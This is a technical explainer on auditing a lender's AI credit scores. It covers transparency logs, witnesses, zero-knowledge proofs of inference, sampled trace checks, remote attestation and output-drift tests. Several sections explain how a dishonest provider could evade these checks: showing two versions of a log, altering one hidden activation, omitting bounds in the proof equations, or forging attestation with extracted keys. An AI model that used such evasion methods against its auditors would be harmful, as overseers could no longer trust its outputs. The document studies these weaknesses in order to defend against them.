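The letters A to H are the hashes of records 1 to 8. Each hash above them is made by joining the two below it and hashing the result, so EF is the hash of E and F together. The specification puts a 0 in front of a record before hashing it and a 1 in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record. Each record can itself be a commitment like $c$, which keeps the scores hidden.

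Suppose our applicant's record is number 6. To show that it is in the tree, the lender supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes: E, GH and ABCD. The applicant

- hashes record 6 to get F,
- combines E and F to get EF,
- combines EF and GH to get EFGH,
- and combines ABCD and EFGH to get the root.

If the result equals the published root, record 6 is in the tree. If the lender had changed 77 to 82 in the record, F would be different, and so would EF, EFGH and the root. To hide the edit, the lender would have to find a second input with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly do. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a tree of about a million records needs 20 hashes.

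Adding records also changes the root, so the applicant needs a way to tell additions from edits. Suppose the applicant saved the root when the tree had six records and its root was the hash of ABCD and EF. After records 7 and 8 arrive, the lender supplies ABCD, EF and GH as a consistency proof. The applicant first combines ABCD and EF and checks the result against the saved root, then combines EF and GH, joins the result to ABCD, and checks this against the new root. If both match, the first six records are unchanged and in the same order. If the lender had deleted record 3 or edited record 5, it could not produce hashes that pass both checks.

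This only works if somebody outside the lender has kept an old root. Otherwise the lender can rebuild the whole tree with different scores, and every proof from the new tree will be valid. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* therefore defines a tamper-evident log as one where auditors can demand proof that an entry is still present and that the current log agrees with earlier versions. Their tree-based log handled over 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits per second, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for a lender.

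### Public logs

Certificate Transparency applied these trees to website certificates, the files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real site. A certification authority that makes a mistake or gets hacked can issue a certificate that lets an impostor pose as a bank. In the system Laurie and colleagues describe, authorities submit their certificates to public append-only logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack one, and the bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. If a log has signed a timestamp for a certificate but cannot later produce an inclusion proof, that is evidence that the log has misbehaved.

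*RFC 9943*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends the design to signed statements of any kind, mainly for software supply chains. The log checks who signed a statement, adds it, and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof, which anyone can verify offline. If a statement is too sensitive to share, the issuer can submit a hash of it instead. This also makes it easier for the lender to delete personal data, because the lender can erase the application and the random value, and the commitment left in the log reveals nothing about the score.

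### False entries and missing ones

Neither system prevents an issuer from logging a false statement. Birkholz and colleagues note that registration proves only that the issuer made the statement. If the lender logs 77% when its model computed 85.8%, all the proofs above are still valid. A proof of inference, described in the next section, addresses this directly. Even without one, a detailed record makes the false statement easier to expose. If the record fixes the application, the weights and the temperature, the lender can no longer replace any of them, and an auditor with access to the model can rerun it and get 85.8%.

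A lender can also leave some predictions out of the log. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that people reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. This works well for browsers, which lose little by rejecting an unlogged certificate. But an applicant who rejects an unlogged refusal still has no loan, so a regulator would have to penalize unlogged decisions.

Sequence numbers make omissions easier to find. The lender gives every application the next number on arrival, before scoring it, and tells the applicant the number. If the log contains 211 and 213 but not 212, the auditor can ask what happened to 212. But an application that never received a number leaves no gap, so the auditor also needs an independent count of applications. A credit agency that supplies data for each application could provide one.

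The same problem arises with AI agents that act on a user's behalf, because the company running the agent usually also writes the log of its actions. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign the receipt and publish it in encrypted form, so that a dishonest operator can't omit or rewrite the entry. The receipt is good evidence of what the agent sent, but this method does not help with a score that never left the lender's computers.

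### Two versions of one log

If the lender runs its own log, it could keep two copies and show the regulator one in which our applicant scored 77%, and the applicant one in which the score is 82%. Each copy has its own root and grows only by additions, so all inclusion and consistency proofs are valid for the audience that sees it. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can miss a log that misbehaves in this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

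Applicants and regulators can catch the lender by comparing roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of records are proof of misconduct. Since the two groups seldom talk to each other, some newer designs use witnesses, independent parties that each remember the last root they signed. A witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the old one, so an honest witness that has signed one version of the records will never sign the other.

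Suppose people accept a root only if four of five witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so the lender would need three dishonest witnesses to get both versions accepted. If only three signatures were required, one dishonest witness could be enough.

### Revealing only the good forecasts

Commitments hide their contents, so a forecaster can make many of them and open only the ones that turn out well. For example, ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. A forecasting company can commit to all 1,024, wait for the outcomes, and open only the one that is entirely right. The signature and timestamp on that commitment are genuine, and the company did write down ten correct answers in advance.

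A public log helps because it shows that the company made 1,024 commitments, though not what they contain. A better remedy is to register the full list of questions beforehand, allow one commitment per question, and set a date by which the company must open every commitment. The company also has to register under a verified identity, or it could enter under 1,024 names. It might still choose easy questions, but everyone can see which ones it chose.

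The rules must also specify how to treat a commitment that is never opened. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, and 70 of them happen. The average squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the forecaster opens only the 70 successes, the average appears to be 0.09. If the auditor instead counts every unopened commitment as an error of 1, hiding the failures raises the average to 0.363, which is worse than opening everything. This is somewhat harsh on a forecaster who accidentally loses a random value, but an auditor usually can't distinguish that from concealment.

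### Signed models and inference receipts

Companies already sign model files. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues) announced a free tool that signs models of any size and format. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends also storing the signatures in a transparency log, so that a company can notice if a rogue employee releases a model in its name. A valid signature shows that a downloaded file is the one the publisher released, but not that a lender used that file to score a particular applicant.

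Inference receipts are meant to fill that gap by providing a signed record for each output. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a receipt that contains the time, hashes of the query and the response, a hash identifying the model's weights, and details of the hardware and software. The response hash is computed from the text alone, with no random value added. That is reasonable for a long answer, but if the response is only a confidence score given as a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone who sees the receipt can recover the score in at most 101 tries. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes similar receipts for services that choose between several models without showing users the choice.

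Most of this work still consists of designs and prototypes. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) reports measurements of a system built to store signed records of an AI system's policy decisions. The system is local and has no public log or witnesses, so it does not address the problem of two versions. In a 2026 internet draft, Sharif states that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

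### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, in enough detail to trace how it functioned and to identify risks. The article does not require tamper-evident logs or mention confidence scores. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of use and the people who verified a match. A lender could therefore comply with Article 12 using an ordinary database that it can edit.

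Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the companies that supply these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months is too short to check predictions about loans that run for years, but financial institutions must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

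These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms. For AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could put a scoring system into service in November 2027 and never come under the Act's logging rules, as long as it does not change the design significantly.

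## Zero-knowledge proof that a given model produced the score

A log can preserve an entry that was false when it was recorded, so an auditor also needs to know whether the lender's model computed the recorded score. The auditor could check by rerunning the model, but the lender would have to hand over its weights. A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets the auditor check the computation without seeing the weights.

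### The statement the lender proves

The lender first publishes a commitment $c_W$ to its model's weights. For an application $x$ and a score $y$, it then proves that it knows weights $W$ that match $c_W$, and that the model with these weights outputs $y$ on $x$.

The proof must show that the prover knows weights that match the commitment and produce the score. A proof that such weights merely exist would be worthless. A commitment is much shorter than a file of weights, so countless other files share it, and some of them would give this applicant 99%, though nobody can feasibly find one. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), which describes a proof system for many kinds of network, therefore requires knowledge soundness, meaning that if a prover succeeds, an efficient procedure that can watch its whole computation could extract the weights from it.

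Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, defines the guarantee for language models. If a provider with realistic computing power submits a proof $\pi^*$ for a wrong output $y^*$, then

$$\Pr[\text{the auditor accepts } \pi^* \text{ for } (c_W, x, y^*)] \leq \text{negl}(\lambda) \quad \text{whenever } y^* \neq f_W(x),$$

where $f_W$ is the model with weights $W$, and negl(λ) is a quantity that becomes tiny as the security setting λ grows. For a model with 32 layers at the usual setting, it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. The weights and all intermediate values stay hidden from the auditor. The lender can hide the application too, in which case the auditor sees only a commitment to it.

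### From a network to equations

Proof systems of this kind calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, which wrap around at $p$ like the hours on a clock. These systems add and multiply easily but cannot round, so the lender has to convert its model to integers, a step called quantization. *BITS UNDER ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) describes a basic scheme that divides every number by a common scale and rounds the result. With 8 bits, the scale is the largest absolute value divided by 127. If the largest weight is 1.27, the scale is 0.01, so a weight of 0.604 becomes 60. A weight of −0.25 becomes −25, which the system stores as $p - 25$.

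The product of 0.60 and 0.77 is computed as 60 × 77 = 4,620, which is in units of 0.0001, but the next layer takes inputs in units of 0.01. The lender therefore divides by 100 and supplies the quotient, 46, and the remainder, 20. The proof establishes that 4,620 = 100 × 46 + 20 and that the remainder is between 0 and 99. Each layer is expressed as a long list of such conditions, called constraints, which all hold only if the lender computed the layer correctly.

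Both ZKTorch and NanoZK prove a network's computation layer by layer. The lender commits to each layer's output and has to use the same commitment for the next layer's input. Otherwise, the lender could prove the first layer on our applicant's data and the last layer on somebody else's.

Quantization changes the model slightly, but it avoids simulating ordinary floating-point arithmetic inside the proof, which Yoon and colleagues found could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

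### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets an auditor check such a sum without adding it up, by reducing the claim about its many terms to a claim about a single random point.

Suppose a layer has the weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and the inputs 2, 1, 3, 2. The lender says that the weighted sum is 21, which is true. Number the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11, and write each list as a formula in the two digits $s$ and $t$:

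$$w(s,t) = 1 + 2s + t, \qquad x(s,t) = 2 + s - t.$$

At position 10, for example, the formulas give the third weight and the third input, which are both 3. The protocol depends on the formulas also having values at points that are not positions in the list, such as $s = 3$ and $t = 4$.

1. The lender adds up $w \cdot x$ over $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, leaves $s$ open, and sends the result, $g_1(s) = 4 + 9s + 4s^2$. The auditor checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 4 + 17 = 21$.
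2. The auditor picks a random value for $s$, say 3, and computes $g_1(3) = 67$. The lender now has to show that the two terms with $s = 3$ add up to 67.
3. The lender sends $g_2(t) = 35 - 2t - t^2$. The auditor checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 35 + 32 = 67$.
4. The auditor picks $t = 4$, computes $g_2(4) = 11$, and compares it with $w(3,4) \cdot x(3,4) = 11 \times 1 = 11$.

If the lender had claimed 22 instead, it could have passed the first check by sending $4 + 10s + 4s^2$. But this formula gives 70 at $s = 3$, while the real terms add up to 67, so the lender would still have to prove a false claim. Two different quadratic formulas agree at most at two points, so the lender avoids detection only if the auditor's random number is one of them. When $p$ has 256 bits, the chance of this in any one round is below 10⁻⁷⁶.

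The last step uses $w(3,4)$, although the weights are secret. The lender can supply this value because it made a polynomial commitment, which fixes a formula and later lets its owner prove the formula's value at one point without revealing the rest. This ties the calculation to the committed weights. (As described here, the messages would still leak a little about the weights, so zero-knowledge versions hide them behind random masks.)

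To check the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the auditor first picks a random weighted combination of the product's million entries. If even one entry is wrong, the combination is almost certainly wrong too. Sumcheck then verifies the combination in ten rounds, whereas repeating the multiplication the usual way would take a billion steps.

An auditor does not have to be online during the proof. The lender can replace each of the auditor's random choices with a hash of everything the lender has sent so far. The lender can't predict this hash before settling on its message. It can put the resulting file in the log with the score, and anyone can check it later.

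### Lookup tables

Networks also use functions, such as the exponential in softmax, that cannot be built from a few additions and multiplications. The usual solution is a public table of inputs and outputs. A lookup argument proves that every pair the lender used appears in the table.

One method, called logUp, does this by comparing sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the lender used 2, 2 and 8. It commits to how often it used each entry: 0, 2, 0 and 1 times. The auditor then picks a random number, say 10, and checks that

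$$\frac{1}{10-2} + \frac{1}{10-2} + \frac{1}{10-8} = \frac{2}{10-2} + \frac{1}{10-8}.$$

Both sides equal ¾. If the lender had used a 3, the left side would include 1/(10 − 3), and the right side could match it only by luck because the counts were fixed before the auditor picked 10. Real tables hold pairs, so the prover first uses another random value to merge each pair into a single number.

### Softmax in whole numbers

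Suppose the lender now separates late repayment from default, and the model gives an applicant logits of 2.40 for "on time", 0.66 for "late" and −0.24 for "default". A crude integer version of softmax might store logits in tenths and exponentials in thousandths. It first subtracts the largest logit from each, which leaves softmax unchanged and keeps every exponential between 0 and 1.

| | On time | Late | Default |
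|---|---|---|---|
| Exact logit | 2.40 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| Exact softmax | 80.2% | 14.1% | 5.7% |
| Logit in tenths | 24 | 7 | −2 |
| After subtracting the largest | 0 | −17 | −26 |
| Exponential from the table, in thousandths | 1,000 | 183 | 74 |
| Divided by the sum of 1,257, in thousandths | 795 | 145 | 58 |

The division works like the rescaling above. For "on time", the lender supplies the quotient 795 and the remainder 685, and the proof shows that 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,257 × 795 + 685 and that the remainder is below 1,257.

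The exact score is 80.2%, but the integer version gives 79.5%, which sends the applicant to review. A proof of 79.5% is still valid, because the integer version does output that number. Most of the error comes from rounding the logits. Using hundredths for the logits and hundred-thousandths for the exponentials brings the score back to 80.2%.

Real systems are much more precise. Wang uses tables with 65,536 entries and measured a mean absolute error of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.0007 percentage points, over 496,000 softmax outputs. An error of that size matters only for a score almost exactly on the threshold. However, the mean doesn't bound the largest error, and it covers only the softmax step, while errors from earlier layers also reach the logits. On a 12-layer test model, the typical error grew more slowly than the number of layers, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ with one approximated layer to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ with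 all twelve.

Yoon and colleagues tested quantization for such proofs on nine language models, including one with 30 billion parameters. Rounding the values passed between layers reduced performance more than rounding the weights, and the lookup tables sometimes reduced it more than either. In several large models, the main source of the loss was the table for the inverse square root, which the network uses to keep its internal values at a standard size. Making only this table more precise brought those models close to their original performance. Using fewer bits or smaller tables often saved less proving time than one would expect, so a provider can't easily justify a crude softmax by the time it saves.

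If a lender makes decisions with the floating-point model but generates proofs with the integer one, the two can disagree about an applicant whose score is near the 80% threshold. Using the integer model for both is safer, and the auditor should then measure calibration on that model too. *Azkaban* (Baluta, 2026) found that earlier zero-knowledge certificates of properties such as fairness could be wrong even when their proofs were valid, because they treated a network as a function of exact real numbers but did the calculations with rounded ones. Azkaban instead computes intervals that account for the rounding. An interval around a confidence score would show the auditor whether rounding could have moved the score across the threshold.

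### Proofs that stop before the score

A proof of inference can cover a model's answer but not its confidence. The code repository of *DeepProve*, a proof system for language models, describes proofs that run from the input tokens to the "argmax", the token with the largest logit. For our lender, such a proof would establish only that "repays" had the larger logit. Logits of 2.4 and 0.6 give a confidence of 85.8%, 1.6 and 0.4 give 76.9%, and 0.61 and 0.60 give 50.2%. The lender could attach any of these scores to the same proof, since "repays" has the larger logit in all three cases.

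The simplest remedy is to make the logits part of the proved output. Anyone who knows the temperature can then compute the score from them. If the lender does not want to reveal the logits, it can include softmax in the proof and publish only the score. Or it could prove only that the score was below 80%, which is enough to show that the abstention followed the lender's rule.

Computing a full softmax should add little work. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, chooses among 50,257 tokens, so its softmax needs about that many exponentials, while according to Wang, one pass through the model takes more than 100 million multiplications.

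### What proofs cost

For years these proofs were too slow for language models. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a general-purpose system could need hundreds of hours to prove a single inference by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. To speed them up, researchers designed methods specifically for neural networks. zkLLM (2024) used A100 data-centre GPUs and introduced techniques for softmax. zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds on a processor with 32 threads. ZKTorch covered 61 common layer types, enough for every model in a standard industry benchmark for small devices.

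Two systems from 2026 prove that a model generated a whole text. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the entire text at once, because a language model can process a finished text in one pass even though it had to write it token by token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also checks the finished sequence, and proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to up to 1,855 tokens a minute.

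Much larger models followed within months. In August 2026, the company Attestable published results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* summarizes them. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which can prove that a reply came from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick.

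| System | Date | Model and hardware | Tokens proved per second | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkAgent | February 2026 | GPT-2 | 2.5 | 0.42 s |
| DeepProve | May 2026 | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve | May 2026 | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B, one H100 GPU | 53 to 77 | 0.16 to 0.65 s |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick 400B, one H100 GPU | 110 | 17 s |

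Speeds from different papers are hard to compare. On a 512-token text, zkAgent was 767 times as fast as zkGPT, which implies about five minutes per token for zkGPT, but zkGPT's own paper reports 25 seconds. A fairer comparison for FlashProve is VerInf, an earlier open-source system that proved the same Llama model. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on a small desktop machine, and its proof was 93.6 gigabytes, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). FlashProve's proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes. The hardware differs, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

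FlashProve gets some of its speed from the model's design. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the prover's work grows with the number of parameters used for each token, which is only about 17 billion for Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve also gains speed by proving many requests together after the model has answered them. A batch of 24 takes almost four minutes, and the speed drops from 111 to 17 tokens per second for a single request. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, but the provider has to do this only once for about 16 million requests.

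*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Few providers would use that much GPU time on every reply. But a provider that has committed to its model and kept the inputs can wait and prove a score only if someone disputes it. Other kinds of evidence take less computation, such as proofs of randomly selected steps and hardware attestation, which the next section covers.

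Proving time is much less of a problem for our lender, since a network that scores loan applications can be far smaller than GPT-2. Wang proved one feed-forward block (the part of a layer that resembles a simple classifier) at GPT-2's full width in about 6.3 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for a lender to do for every applicant.

### False scores with valid proofs

Besides committing to a rigged model, a dishonest lender can run a sound one on false data. If the applicant earns €3,000 a month and the lender enters €2,000, the proof will still verify. The applicant can detect this if the lender has to disclose the input, or the random value needed to recompute the commitment to it. Data from a credit agency is harder to check, because the applicant may never have seen it. The agency could sign its data, and the proof could include a check of the signature. Similarly,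 when a software agent's model uses an outside tool, zkAgent's proof also covers where the tool's answer came from. The proof should also cover the conversion of the raw application into numbers, or the lender could put the applicant in the wrong income band.

Developers often add temperature scaling after finishing the model, so it is easy to leave out of the proof. A proof that ends at the logits does not support a score that the lender rescales afterward. If the commitment includes the temperature and the proof includes dividing the logits by it, the lender has to use the same temperature for everyone. This assumes that everyone sees the same commitment, so the witnesses who guard against people being shown different versions of a log are useful here too.

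When a language model states its confidence in words, the percentage is part of the text, so a proof that ends at the chosen token does cover it. But models usually pick tokens at random, according to their probabilities. If a model would write "77%" in one out of twenty replies, a lender that wants this number needs twenty attempts on average, and it can then prove the attempt that worked. Always choosing the most likely token prevents this. Otherwise, someone has to fix the randomness beforehand. For example, the lender could commit to a random string, the applicant could then send another, and a hash of the two could determine every choice. The lender also has to commit to the prompt, given how much Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer changes its confidence.

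The proof software may also contain mistakes. Chen and colleagues distinguish the security of the cryptographic protocol from the correctness of the equations that represent the model, and a small omission in the equations can break the guarantee. In the softmax example, the proof established that 1,000,000 = 1,257 × 795 + 685 and that the remainder was below 1,257. If a programmer forgets the condition on the remainder, the lender can satisfy the equation with a quotient of 700 and a remainder of 120,100, and the proof will be accepted for a false confidence of 70%.

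FlashProve's developers tried to rule out such errors by using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow second verifier in Lean, which provably accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. It agreed with the fast verifier on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the developers do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for Attestable's system because, according to noze, its technical post does not name the proof system it uses.

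The security of some systems also depends on how their public parameters were generated. ZKTorch's commitments use parameters that several parties generate together from a secret number, and anyone who learned that number could forge proofs. The number stays secret as long as at least one party is honest, so a lender should not be allowed to generate the parameters alone.

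## Cheaper evidence that the claimed model produced the score

Full proofs are practical for our lender's small network but still take a lot of computation for large language models. Three main substitutes need much less computation than a full proof but require more trust: an auditor can spot-check the computation, the provider can run the model on hardware that signs a record of its software, or outsiders can run statistical tests on the outputs.

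### Opening a few values from the run

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a protocol in which the auditor checks a small random part of a run. Each neuron in a network holds a number called its activation, which it computes from neurons in the previous layer:

$$a_j = \phi\Bigl(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Bigr)$$

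Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $\phi$ is a fixed function. A run's trace consists of all its activations. The protocol assumes that someone has already published a correct commitment to the model's weights.

1. The lender runs the model on an application, puts the trace in a Merkle tree, and sends the auditor the root and the output.
2. The auditor replies with a random number, which selects a path through the network from an output neuron back to the input.
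3. For each neuron on the path, the lender opens its activation, the activations that feed into it, and the weights between them.
4. The auditor checks these values against the two commitments and checks that each neuron on the path satisfies the equation.

Suppose two neurons with activations 1 and 2 feed into the "defaults" logit with weights 0.4 and 0.1. The logit should then be 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so if the lender committed to 1.2, the check fails.

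A path includes every layer and ends at the input, which the lender cannot choose. Checking single random neurons would be simpler, but Anchuri and colleagues found that the traces of different models usually diverge only in late layers, so most such checks would pass even if the lender had run a different model.

The protocol relies on a statistical assumption called trace separation. Under this assumption, if two models' outputs differ by at least a set distance, their traces also differ by at least a set distance, except with a small probability $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$. If the path test misses such a difference with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$, a provider that secretly runs another model goes undetected with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$.

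No theorem establishes trace separation for real networks, so Anchuri and colleagues tested it. They trained one ResNet-18 image classifier to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from squirrels, then compared them on 3,522 dog pictures with 50 random paths each. The average difference along a path was never below 0.070. They also compared the chat and base versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on 25 texts. The mean difference grew from about 0.013 in the first of 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. When they tried to forge traces for false outputs, every forgery differed measurably from the real trace.

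However, these figures measure the distance between two traces, while the auditor checks only whether a neuron's value follows from its inputs. If a provider alters one activation and computes everything after it correctly, the trace may be far from the real one and still pass nearly every check.

The protocol took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a Llama-2-7B trace, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a full proof on the same computer. Full proofs have become much faster since zkLLM, though. The protocol's sampled proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. The protocol also isn't zero-knowledge, so each audit reveals some of the lender's weights.

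### Changing only the score

Suppose the lender runs the right model and wants to lower our applicant's score from 85.8% to 76.9%. The auditor can compute softmax from the committed logits and would detect a change to the reported score alone, so the lender has to falsify the trace.

If the lender raises the "defaults" logit from 0.6 to 1.2, the auditor catches it half the time, because the path starts at one of only two output neurons. The lender is less likely to be caught if it cheats one layer earlier. Suppose that layer has 512 neurons, and one of them feeds into "defaults" with a weight of 0.5 and has no effect on "repays". The lender overstates this neuron's activation by 1.2, which raises the "defaults" logit by 0.6. Both logits follow correctly from the committed activations, so only a check of the altered neuron would fail, and a random path reaches that neuron with probability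 1/512.

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that a single path cannot guarantee a detection probability above $1/N$, where $N$ is the width of the widest layer. With 512 neurons, the auditor would need about 1,530 independent paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. If the lender made the same change for 1,000 applicants and the auditor checked one path for each, the auditor would have an 86% chance of catching at least one. The method is therefore much better at detecting repeated changes than at settling one applicant's complaint.

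The formal guarantee doesn't cover this change. It applies only when a provider runs a different model and the output differs by more than the set distance. If that distance is ten percentage points, a change of 8.9 points isn't covered. The paper notes that for models with two possible answers, the guarantee extends to arbitrary cheating, because the only way to cheat is to flip the answer. But our lender can send the applicant to review without changing the answer from "repays". Protection against arbitrary cheating remains an open problem for language models.

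*Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in a simpler sampling protocol, where a provider can compute every intermediate value honestly and then report a false result. To catch this, the auditor recomputes a random share of the cases in full. If the auditor recomputes 10% of them, it has about a 96% chance of catching a lender that altered 30 scores, but only a 10% chance of catching one that altered a single score. The auditor also needs access to the model.

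Another approach is to cryptographically prove a random sample of the computation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 chunks and proved five of them: the first, the last and three chosen at random. If one of the 161 chunks between the first and last is false, an audit has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of catching it, so a 95% chance takes 160 independent audits of the same falsification. The proof of the last chunk shows that the chosen token follows from the values before it, but does not cover a reported probability.

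The random choice of which chunks to check must come from outside the provider. If it came from a hash of the provider's own messages, as in a full proof, the provider could keep changing its false trace until the hash selected only valid chunks. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2.

Some protocols can detect small changes more reliably. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to the logits it used and, for an audited request, proves how far they were from those of the full-precision model. If the score is computed from the committed logits, this ties the score to that model, up to the tolerated difference. Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method for two parties that both know the model but disagree about its output. A referee repeatedly halves the part of the trace that must contain the first disagreement until one neuron is left, then checks that neuron.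 With a million neurons, this takes about 20 rounds. If at least one party is honest, the referee accepts the correct claim however small the difference, but the method requires honest parties to get exactly the same numbers.

### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment is part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the computer, including software controlled by the owner. Outsiders can use remote attestation to check which program is running inside. The chip hashes the program when it starts and signs the hash together with a fresh random number from the auditor. The private signing key is supposed to stay inside the chip, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the expected program's, the auditor accepts the attestation.

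The attestation report covers a program, not a score. To tie a score to the claimed model and the application, the program has to check the hashes of the weights and the temperature before using them, then sign the score together with the application. The report should include the public key for these signatures, because otherwise the lender could sign scores outside the program. The program also has to include the temperature step, as a full proof must.

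The auditor also has to know what the program hash stands for. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, therefore conclude that attestation needs open-source software and a way to distribute or verify model hashes. In their tests of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 GPU, attestation reduced throughput by 15.4% with one request at a time and by 2.9% with 64 concurrent requests, which is closer to how a busy service operates.

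This approach has low overhead, but the auditor has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets using a device placed between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Both work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. Fixing this requires new hardware. Computers in guarded data centres are safer because the attacker needs physical access to the machine.

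That is less reassuring when the suspected attacker is the provider, since a provider such as a lender can open its own servers. An auditor should prefer machines run by an independent cloud company, and needs separate evidence that the model runs on them.

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its signing keys. The paper also notes that TEE.fail can expose a certification key on Intel's system. Anyone with such a key can sign a genuine-looking report for a program that never ran, so auditors have to stop accepting chips with known breaks. Putting each report in a public log when it is made helps a little, because someone who obtains the key later cannot backdate a false report.

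*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists subverted attestation as a threat from companies that deploy models, and finds none of twenty governance mechanisms adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. A lender has far fewer resources than a state, but published attacks tend to get cheaper to repeat.

### Why the same model gives different numbers

Statistical tests usually require no help from the provider, but they have to allow for numerical noise. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In a language model service, the order often depends on how many other requests the computer is processing.

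*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. Software can remove this variation on fixed hardware, and *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two popular systems for serving models, have adopted such a method. But an auditor and a provider often use different hardware and software, so a test generally has to compare distributions of outputs.

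### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, test whether a service has changed since an earlier date. They send it the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They make ten requests on each date, average each token's log probabilities, and compute the mean absolute difference between the two dates' averages. If two tokens averaged −0.20 and −1.70 on the first date, and −0.24 and −1.58 on the second, the result is (0.04 + 0.12)/2 = 0.08. To see whether noise could explain a difference, they repeatedly shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups and count how often the groups differ by at least as much.

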